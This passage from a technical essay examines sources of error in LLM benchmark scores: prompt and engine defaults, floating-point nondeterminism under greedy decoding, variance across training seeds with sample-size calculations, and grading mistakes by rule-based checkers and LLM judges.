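Prompts can also affect two models differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three formats: the bare question, the question inside the model's chat template (markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), and the template with added instructions for mathematics. Instruction-tuned models did best with the template and instructions, and worst with the bare question. Base models without instruction tuning, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without a template. If a paper tests a base model and its post-trained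 version with the same template, part of the gain may come from learning the format. Testing each model with its own best format would show how much of the gain remains without this effect.

### Frameworks, inference engines and clusters

An evaluation framework combines the prompts, the software that runs the model and the code that extracts answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models on AIME'24 in two frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, with three seeds each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. The paper describes framework differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but the difference for S1.1-7B was 4.5 points. That difference is uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 points based on the model's standard deviation of 3.2 points between seeds elsewhere in the paper. Two models and three seeds are too few to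 show how much the framework matters.

They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. AIME'24 scores differed across clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Each score is an average over ten seeds, and five such averages would typically span about 4 points by chance. A span of 6 is therefore unremarkable, and a span of 8 is only weak evidence that the cluster affects scores.

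In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested how scores depend on the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates tokens. They compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, using five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU fixed and decoded greedily, one question at a time. The largest spread was 16.6 points, between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's GSM8K scores of 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

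Hidden defaults caused much of that gap. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Anyone who knows about such defaults can correct them, but the engine is often hard to identify. Pape and colleagues found that only 36% of the 2,257 conference papers that ran models locally and released no code named the engine.

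The three Qwen3 models, which are newer, were much less sensitive on GSM8K, where scores differed by at most 0.4 points between engines. On GPQA Diamond, the gap was still 3.5 to 5.3 points. Qwen3-4B scored 35.9% with transformers and 38.9% with llama.cpp, and each engine gave the same score with all twelve seeds. Repeating the evaluation on one engine would therefore give a standard deviation of zero, even though switching engines changes the score by three points.

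These GPQA differences don't show that some engines are better. If the mean of p_q(1 − p_q) were 0.1, as assumed earlier for AIME, the scores of six independent rollouts on 198 questions would typically span 5.7 points, so each engine's greedy answers look much like another random rollout. Pape and colleagues also found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

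Because of rounding, the same weights and prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models, keeps between two and three significant digits. FP32, the 32-bit format, keeps about seven.

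Every token score depends on sums of thousands of numbers, which a GPU may divide among its cores. The programs that do this, called kernels, add the numbers in an order that depends on the shape of the calculation, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The shape changes with the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. The type and number of GPUs can also change the order.

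Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to the timing of parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes this. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave identical results, but computing one row alone gave a different result from computing it in a batch of 2,048. The batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it, so each user's results vary unpredictably. Timing can still matter in particular engines, such as LMDeploy, where Pape and colleagues found that it decides between tokens with exactly equal scores.

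A tiny numerical difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model assigned 49.8% to "know" and 43.9% to "have" in one run, but 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know" in another. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers then diverge. Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

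Those two continuations are equally correct, so different text doesn't always change a score. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025, oral presentation). They ran four models under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation, in points, of greedy-decoding scores across the configurations.

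| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger than the 9.2, though the abstract's description of that figure as "up to 9% variation" could suggest otherwise. Across just the six configurations with A100 GPUs, the BF16 score ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. The two DeepSeek models reason at length, which gives a small difference more time to grow. The Qwen-based model's outputs first diverged at about token 46 on average, and every AIME question produced more than one distinct output.

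The standard deviation of 9.2 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only twelve scores, and its 95% interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.5 points. Even the lower end is above the 5.8 points calculated earlier for one sampled run on AIME. For a model that reasons at length, changing the hardware or batch size under greedy decoding can therefore add as much error as changing the evaluation seed does under ordinary sampling.

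Later results also suggest that scores vary less between runs when answers are short. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that the same prompt scored between 61.0% and 64.3% on GSM8K in different runs, with up to 9.8% of the questions changing between right and wrong. On classification tasks, at most 1.5% changed. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) describes greedy decoding as deterministic given the weights. That isn't strictly true, but the model answers in that paper were at most eight tokens long, so the resulting error is probably small.

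### Remedies and the limits of temperature zero

Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminates the variation but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which saves memory by storing the weights in BF16 and converting each layer to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in all six configurations they tried, the same as in full FP32, while using 34% less memory. LayerCast still does its arithmetic in FP32, so it probably saves little time.

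Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were then identical. In a speed test with Qwen3-8B, the running time rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding these kernels to SGLang, another inference engine, with an average slowdown of 34%. The SGLang version also makes sampling above temperature zero repeatable when the seed is fixed. At release it worked only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and on at most two GPUs. Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU or a different software version, so two laboratories may still get different scores.

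Averaging over many sampled answers reduces the error from rounding differences without special software. A rounding difference makes a fixed seed produce different answers, so averaging reduces its effect along with the rest of the sampling error. Yuan and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0.7 under six configurations, with 64 rollouts per AIME question. The standard deviation across configurations was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Rollout error alone would give about 0.7 points, although they describe numerical precision as an additional source of variance.

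Temperature zero removes only the random draw of tokens. Greedy scores can still change with the batch size, engine or GPU, and repeating the evaluation on an unchanged setup may not reveal this, because the answers may be the same each time. Even a reproducible greedy score can be far from the model's usual performance, as with the 43.3% and 54% on AIME. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling with several runs where compute allows, and FP32 for a single greedy run. When comparing two training methods, both models also need the same engine, version and hardware, and a token limit that neither often reaches.

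## Variation between training runs of the same recipe

Each training seed gives a different model, usually with a somewhat different score, and this variation adds the training term T to the variance of a gain. Let σ be the standard deviation of one recipe's scores across training seeds. If both recipes have the same σ, T is 2σ².

### What a training seed changes

In supervised fine-tuning, the seed controls very little. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The seed set the starting values of some of those matrices and the order of the training examples. The examples, the number of steps and the test stayed the same. Order matters because each update starts from the weights that earlier updates left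 behind. (A data sampler that ignores the seed would hide this part of the variation.)

Reinforcement learning adds randomness from the rollouts. The model generates its own training data, so a chance difference at one step changes the data it generates at later steps. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time and GRPO samples eight rollouts per group. All eight fail in 66% of groups, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. If exactly one succeeds, that rollout gets a weight of about +2.6. If the update raises the success rate to 10%, the chance of at least one success in the next group rises from 34% to 57%. One run may therefore start learning a type of problem much earlier than another run of the same recipe. Larger groups weaken this effect. With 64 rollouts, 96% of groups would contain a success even at a 5% success rate.

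This feedback is a reason to expect a larger σ from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning. The measurements below can't confirm that difference because none of them come from repeated runs of both kinds of training on the same model and benchmark.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same model. Rounding differences can change a rollout during training, just as they can change greedy answers during evaluation, and the changed rollout then alters the next update.

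### Why more rollouts cannot reveal it

The pass@1 of one trained model is m + u, where m is the recipe's average score over all possible seeds and u is that run's deviation from the average. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of m + u, but they can't separate m from u, because u is the same in every rollout from that model. A confidence interval from resampled questions has the same limitation, because it describes only how the gap between two particular models would change with other questions.

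In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) compare GRPO with their own variant, Cue-GRPO, which gives extra weight to rarer kinds of correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods and three seeds, then drew 256 rollouts for each of 90 AIME problems. With 23,040 answers per model, the rollout error in each score is below 0.2 points.

| Training seed | GRPO, pass@1 (%) | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 (%) | Lead, in points |
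|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 |

For the main pair, trained with seed 42, Cao and colleagues resampled the problems and got a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.6 points for Cue-GRPO's lead. GRPO scored higher with the other two seeds, and the average lead is 0.13 points, so a reader with only the main pair would wrongly conclude that Cue-GRPO improves pass@1 by about a point. The interval does support the claim that the Cue-GRPO model in that pair is probably better on such problems than the GRPO model, but much of its lead came from an unusually weak GRPO run. When Cao and colleagues trained both methods again with seed 42 for a separate experiment, the lead was 0.4 points.

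That separate experiment compared plain GRPO with six variants to find out which parts of the method help. The seven models had pass@1 scores between 7.7% and 8.7%, almost exactly the range that GRPO alone covered with three seeds, so one run per variant isn't enough to rank the variants on this measure.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose both methods have the same σ and each gets n independent training runs. The difference between their average scores has a variance of 2σ²/n. To detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

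n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

If σ is 1 point, detecting a one-point gain takes 16 runs per method, or 32 in total. If σ is 2 points, it takes 63 per method. σ must include all sources of variation in the final scores, including the rollout error of each evaluation. If training contributes 1.0 point and an AIME evaluation at avg@32 contributes another 1.0, σ is 1.4 and the requirement doubles from 16 to 32 runs per method.

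Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about what went wrong in one practitioner's projects, uses the same formula with a σ of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, 2 points takes 99, and 1 point takes 393. The formula needs the standard deviation between separate runs, and Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run, the error from a small test, or the spread across evaluation seeds that often appears beside a score.

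Papers that repeat their training at all often use three seeds. With three runs per method and a σ of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is √(2/3), or 0.82 points. Because σ has to be estimated from the same six scores, the 95% interval is ±2.78 standard errors instead of ±1.96, or about ±2.3 points. A measured gain of one point would be compatible with anything from a loss of 1.3 to a gain of 3.3, and the minimum detectable difference is about 3 points. The formula that gives 16 runs treats σ as known. Allowing for its estimation raises that number only to 17, but the correction is large when there are only a few runs.

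Researchers can sometimes save runs by giving both methods the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. If r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, the number of pairs needed is 15.7σ²(1 − r)/δ². A correlation of 0.5 would halve the 16 runs per method to eight. Pairing helps when a seed raises or lowers both methods' scores together, for example through the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, the two models' rollouts diverge once their updates differ, so a shared seed may have little lasting effect.

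Pairing runs makes the result less precise when their scores aren't correlated. Three pairs give only three differences for estimating the error, so the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side. If the correlation r is zero, the ±2.3 points become ±3.5. Pairing narrows the interval only if r is above about 0.58 with three seeds, or above 0.14 with ten.

In the results of Cao and colleagues, pairing runs by seed reduces the variation on one measure but not on the other. On pass@1, the three leads have a standard deviation of 0.78 points, which is higher than the 0.61 expected if the runs were unrelated. On pass@256 (at least one correct answer in 256 rollouts), pairing reduces the standard deviation from about 4.0 points to 1.0. Cue-GRPO led there with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points, and the paired 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 6.0. Pass@256 is the more relevant measure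 because the method was designed to help with many attempts per problem, and the evidence for a gain on it is reasonably good. However, the reduction depends on a correlation of about 0.97 between the paired scores, estimated from only three pairs. Unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. Choosing the narrower interval after seeing both would therefore overstate the precision, so researchers should decide whether to pair before they see the results.

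### Measured run-to-run deviations

Published values of σ differ by a factor of about fifty. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest. In its method, a model writes its own problems and learns from a copy of itself that also sees a worked solution. The researchers trained the small Gemma 4 E2B model with three seeds and found standard deviations from 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the benchmark.

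| Source | Training | Benchmark | σ, in points | Runs per method to detect one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Reinforcement learning | Not stated | about 5 | 393 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning, 35B Qwen | 1,000 Greek questions | 4.4 | 304 |
| Sick and colleagues | Self-training, Gemma 4 E2B | GSM8K | 1.2 | 23 |
| Cao and colleagues | GRPO, 7B Qwen | AIME, 90 problems | 0.6 | 6 |
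| Cao and colleagues | Cue-GRPO, 7B Qwen | AIME, 90 problems | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sick and colleagues | Self-training, Gemma 4 E2B | MMLU, with reasoning | 0.1 | 1 |

The last column applies the formula as if both methods had the σ shown. Its smallest values are too optimistic because one run is not enough to estimate σ. Every σ in the table except Verma's comes from three runs, so it is as uncertain as an estimate from three evaluation seeds. For a measured σ of 1.2 points, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 7.5 points. Pooling the repeats of two methods that vary equally narrows the interval to 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

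The three Greek models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a question-sampling error of ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as roughly twice as large. If the ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7, and the measured σ is about 2.5 times that. Even the low end of the interval for σ is above 1.7, so it is fairly safe to say that training variation is the larger of the two errors, but how many times larger is uncertain.

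Most of the fall to 68.7% may come from one model answering "unknown" to logic problems whose correct answer was "true". With a different seed, accuracy on these problems fell from 84.7% to 17.3%. If the three possible answers ("true", "false" and "unknown") count equally within logic, and logic counts for a third of the total, this alone lowers the overall score by 7.5 points. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Both changes affected many answers at once, so a larger test of the same kind wouldn't have averaged them away.

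Two scores are near 76% and one is far below, which also looks more like an occasional failed run than ordinary scatter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that about one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. If the rate is one in three, then when two identical recipes are compared using a single run of each, exactly one run would fail 44% of the time, producing a false gap of about eight points.

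After the repeat runs, they withdrew five conclusions because the gap between the best and worst seed was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs. In one follow-up test, they had predicted that training on the 15,607 best-structured examples would score more than two points higher than training on the same number of random examples. The scores were 69.5% and 69.0%.

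Seed variance that can obscure a small effect may not matter for a large one. The same three models had typical reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, which is about as much relative variation as in their accuracy. But the original model used about 1,000 words, so no plausible seed effect could explain the reduction.

Sick and colleagues' results suggest that σ depends partly on how much training changes a model's score. On their benchmarks, σ was between 8% and 25% of the gain over the starting model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model gained 1.2 points when it reasoned before answering, with a σ of 0.1, and 10.2 points when it answered directly, with a σ of 0.8. They attribute the 0.1 to the size of the test, but the test was the same in both cases. All runs start from the same weights, so runs that change little also differ little from each other. The Greek training is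 an exception. It barely changed the best scores, yet it had the second-largest σ in the table, perhaps because it changed the model's behaviour so much.

Some of the new method's leads over rival methods in that paper are smaller than σ. On GSM8K, the new method scored 80.9% and a rival called R-Zero scored 80.3%. The paper reports σ only for the new method, at 1.2 points. If R-Zero varies as much, establishing a true difference of 0.6 points would take 63 runs of each. The averages over several benchmarks are steadier, with a σ of 0.3 to 0.4, partly because each benchmark's score came from a separately trained model, so averaging the scores also averages over training runs. If one model had produced all the scores, a single bad run could have lowered every one.

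Verma's value of 5 points deserves less weight than the others. Verma doesn't state how many runs or which test it comes from, and a small test would add rollout error to it. Verma also reports that storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format made σ three times smaller. If each of the two estimates came from three runs, a ratio that large in either direction would arise by chance one time in five. In the same chapter, a five-point gain is described as defensible with three runs in a table caption, but the formula next to it gives 16 runs. The chapter's explanation of the calculation is sound, but researchers should use their own σ.

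Single-run tables sometimes show signs of the same problem. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama-2-7B scores 79.0 on reading questions after training on data with 20% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, 52.2 with 30% replaced and 73.9 with 40%. More wrong answers are unlikely to have improved the model by 22 points, so an unlucky run at 30% is a plausible explanation. The paper describes extra seeds only for a different task.

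### The cost of another run

Researchers usually justify single runs by the compute that repeated runs would need. The machine learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), a paper on choosing which training questions need human answers, replies "No", citing "the substantial computational cost" and adding that "error bars are rarely reported in LLM RLVR studies". Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) answer "Yes" in *Focal Reward* because they averaged over several evaluations, but explain that "we do not repeat all RL training runs with multiple random seeds". They also cite the compute required, and promise to add repeated runs for the main comparison where feasible.

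Extra seeds cost little for small models. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, a GRPO run took 8,000 steps at 4.7 seconds each, or 10.4 hours on one H800 GPU, and a Cue-GRPO run took 11.1 hours. One more seed for both methods would take about 22 GPU-hours and cost roughly $65 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Sixteen seeds for both would take 345 GPU-hours, which is two weeks on one GPU or less than two days on eight, and cost about $1,000. The paper's tables already cover 18 trained models, including four for extra seeds and seven for the comparison of variants. Using six of those seven runs for more seeds instead would have doubled the seeds in the main comparison from three to six per method.

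The first repeat of a run is the most informative because it provides the first estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend repeating a run before testing any variants. They count their own check as one additional run, although three seeds require two.

With one run per method, the minimum detectable difference is about 4σ, so single runs are adequate only when σ is no more than a quarter of the gain, or 0.25 points for a one-point gain. *Smart Picks in the Dark* claims average leads of 1.6 points on benchmarks close to its training data and 2.4 on others, which would require a σ of no more than 0.4 and 0.6 points respectively. Some of the measured values are that low, but this recipe's σ can't be known without a repeat run. The paper also reports that its method trains 2.75 times faster than training on the full set of labelled questions, so two runs of the method would take less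 time than one run of that baseline.

The argument that repeat runs cost too much is stronger for *Focal Reward*, whose experiments used 32 H800 GPUs and models of up to 30 billion parameters. The method changes how much each grading criterion counts during training, and its average gains over the strongest baseline are between 1.4 and 2.5 points. The paper's results table allows a rough check without new runs. It lists two versions of both the new method and the main baseline, which differ only in the initial weights of the criteria. If those weights make no difference, the two versions can be treated as repeat runs. Their average scores differ by 0.1 to 0.9 points across the three models, which implies a σ of about 0.4. Averaged over both versions, the new method leads the main baseline by 2.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, each with a standard error of about 0.4. Chance differences between runs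 are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, unless both versions shared a training seed and so varied less than independent runs would.

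## Errors in judging whether an answer matches the reference

Some of the variation between training runs may come from the grader. The weakest of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek models often left out the requested answer line. A grader that reads only that line would mark such responses wrong even if they reached the right answer.

When a question has a reference answer, the grader only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing, which is a narrower task than choosing the better of two responses. Graders still make mistakes because a correct answer can be written in many ways. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in forms their rules don't cover, while LLM judges more often accept wrong or unfinished answers.

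### How a checker reaches a verdict

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the model ends its response with "The probability is 0.5." A rule-based checker first extracts the final answer from the text. Prompts often tell the model to put its answer in a box using LaTeX, the notation models usually use for mathematics. If the checker finds no box, it may look for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last number in the response. Taking the last number gives 0.5 here, but it would give 3 if the model had added "as shown in step 3". Strict extraction, which accepts only the requested format, would find no answer.

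The checker then normalises the answer by removing characters that don't affect its meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and the final full stop. If it keeps the full stop, the next step may fail to read "0.5." as a number.

Finally, the checker tests whether the two answers are equivalent. A string comparison rejects "0.5" if the reference is "1/2". A numeric comparison calculates both values and accepts the answer if they are close enough. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to test whether the difference between the answers simplifies to zero, which also works for formulas such as 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2.

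Each step can fail separately. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites *Tulu 3* for the finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

An LLM judge reads the reference and the model's answer, usually along with the question, and decides whether the answer matches the reference. It can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rule-based checker rejected this match.

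### Equivalent answers that checkers reject

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers without using any model's responses. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of such a rewrite is an error, so nobody has to label the results. The audit also included changes that make an answer wrong, and it produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

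| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation; fractions written as decimals |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Software errors that left no verdict |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction (the default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

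The last two rows are configurations of one library, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. A paper that names the library should therefore also state the configuration, which can affect the score. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default configuration's failures. The default configuration often accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop or a line break.

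The four percentages are not strictly comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. Also, 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3% and the top two checkers swap places, although Xin describes the order as unchanged.

These percentages are not false negative rates for any real model. Xin cautions that real outputs don't contain the different rewrites at equal rates. The audit also doesn't estimate the effect on any benchmark score, which depends on how often a model writes its answers in a form the checker rejects. The default Math-Verify configuration rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation. If 1% of a model's correct answers contain such a change, the checker wrongly rejects about 0.4% of all its correct answers, and if 5% do, it rejects about 1.9%.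 Two models with these two rates that both solve 70% of the questions would score about one point apart.

The checkers also differ in which answers they misjudge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. In Xin's audit, the default Math-Verify configuration accepted every unreduced fraction of this kind, while the cascade returned no verdict on any of them.

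The cascade was also the only checker that accepted answers off by one. It did so whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so this fault can't affect AIME scores.

### Error rates on real responses

To measure how often checkers reject correct answers in real responses, Huang, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses to problems from four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, at least 99% of the answers that three common checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. On general science questions, they rejected between 42% and 65%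 of the correct answers.

The type of answer has a large effect on these errors. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with rule-based grading on Korean university-entrance problems with integer answers, and the two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a symbolic checker with the judge gpt-5.5 on AIME and on NuminaMath, a large collection of problems with many kinds of answer. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded physics olympiad answers with rules and sent every rejected answer to an LLM judge.

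| Comparison | Responses | Typical answers | Judge accepts, rules reject | Rules accept, judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 70,431 | Integers | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, AIME | 299 | Integers | 0.7% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, NuminaMath | 698 | Formulas, sets, numbers | 17.9% | 0.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 6,720 | Equations, values with units, phrases | 26.1% | Not tested |

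Choosing between rules and a judge changes few verdicts on integer answers, so AIME scores contain little grading error, though the small number of questions makes them noisy in other ways. The choice matters much more for physics answers. In StudyBench, the rules alone accepted 11.0% of the answers, while the rules and judge together accepted 37.1%. A new method graded one way therefore can't be compared with a baseline graded the other way.

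Extraction can go wrong even when the answers are integers. Park and colleagues found 20 disagreements in the 44,982 responses that contained a box or consisted only of the answer. Nearly all the other disagreements came from rules for guessing the answer from a phrase or the last line, which typically picked up an intermediate number from a long derivation. The 99.31% figure also excludes the quarter of responses in which the rules found no answer, and many checkers would mark those wrong.

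Agreement was about half a point lower when models reasoned at length, because the guessing rules then applied to 46% of responses instead of 26%. A training method that lengthens responses could therefore change the grading error by up to about half a point.

When a model judge accepts an answer that a rule-based checker rejects, either may be right. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge is always right, which implies that their rules recognise only 30% of correct answers. Wang and colleagues checked by hand. In their first audit, of 400 responses, a judge with eight billion parameters accepted 59 that the checker had rejected and rejected none that it had accepted. They then compared the checker with gpt-5.5 on 997 responses and found 127 that only gpt-5.5 accepted.

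One of the researchers read 40 of those 127 without seeing which grader had given which verdict. Six responses ended too early to assess. Among the other 34, the checker failed to read or match a correct answer in 18, the reference answer was defective in six, and the judge was wrong in ten. The kind of failure largely predicted which grader was wrong. When the checker had reported a parsing error, the checker or the reference was at fault in 21 of 22 cases. When the response contained no boxed answer, the judge was at fault in eight of nine, each time because it gave credit to a response that had stopped before reaching an answer. Weighting the sample to represent all 127 disagreements gives about 87 errors by the checker or the reference and 40 by the judge.

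Those 87 errors are 8.7% of all the responses and 10.5% of the responses that the checker rejected. The false negative rate is their share of all correct answers, which is about 34% if the 168 responses the checker accepted were correct and the judge missed no correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, but that is a share of rejections and can't be used as a false negative rate.

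The 34% is also much higher than one should expect on an ordinary benchmark. The NuminaMath problems were selected because a model had failed all eight attempts at each one under the same kind of checker, and that selection favours problems with unreadable or wrong reference answers. Any "hard" test set built from problems a model fails will contain more grading errors for the same reason.

### Judges that fall behind the models

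A judge's accuracy also depends on which model's answers it grades. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad problems, came with a small judge called Omni-Judge. For the paper, four students labelled 100 answers from three models of the time, with two students labelling each answer. GPT-4o matched the human verdicts in 98% of cases, according to the conference slides, and Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o more than 90% of the time.

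In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the Omni-MATH benchmark by hand and released it as Omni-MATH-2. They compared Omni-Judge with a stronger judge, GPT-5 mini, and asked experts to settle the disagreements. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. They conclude that Omni-Judge can't separate models of different ability, even when the models score well below 100%, and that harder problems need more capable judges.

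The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the two judges disagreed, so the effect on a score depends on how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on 5% of answers, for example, Omni-Judge would have graded about 5% of all answers wrongly.

More recent judges still disagree on more than 1% of answers. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of organising groups of AI agents on the 4,181 problems of Omni-MATH-2 that have a checkable answer. They regraded the saved answers with two other open judges, and pairs of judges disagreed on 3.4% to 5.8% of the answers. Yang and colleagues reasonably treat this as strong agreement, since the methods they compare differ by several points or more. This disagreement would be too large to ignore when assessing a one-point gain, especially as it was concentrated on the hard problems where collaboration between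 agents mattered most.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges against a programmatic checker. The best agreed with it on 92% to 97% of mathematics answers, and a majority vote among three of the best judges improved accuracy across all tasks by only 0.06 points. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors by the checker, as it did in the responses that Wang and colleagues read.

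### Wrong reference answers

A grader can't correct for a wrong reference unless it solves the problem itself. Wang and colleagues found ten defective references among their 354 NuminaMath problems, or 2.8%. In one problem about finding the largest palindrome, the reference answer was 4884, but the correct answer is 49894. Other references were cut off or garbled, or listed only one of two solutions. The researchers found these by investigating suspicious cases, so there may be more.

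Such errors are easy to mistake for failures of reasoning. Two of the researchers had independently classified 18 problems as ones where a model knew every intermediate step but couldn't combine them. Five of the 18 turned out to have defective references. In a sixth, the model gave the right maximum in one box and the points where it occurs in another, and the checker read only the second box.

The Hugging Face page for *Omni-MATH-2*, a revision of *Omni-MATH*, lists 647 edited problems, or 14.6% of the total. Another 247 are tagged because they need a proof, an estimate or an image, or have a defect such as a missing reference answer. Neither of the judges that Ballon and colleagues compared identified what was wrong with the tagged problems.

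When a reference is wrong, both models are usually marked wrong on that question, so the error rarely creates a gain. Wrong references matter most when scores are high. If 2.8% of a benchmark's references are wrong and two models score around 95%, more than half of each model's apparent mistakes could be errors in the benchmark.

### How grading error changes a gain

Let a be a model's true accuracy, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − FNR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

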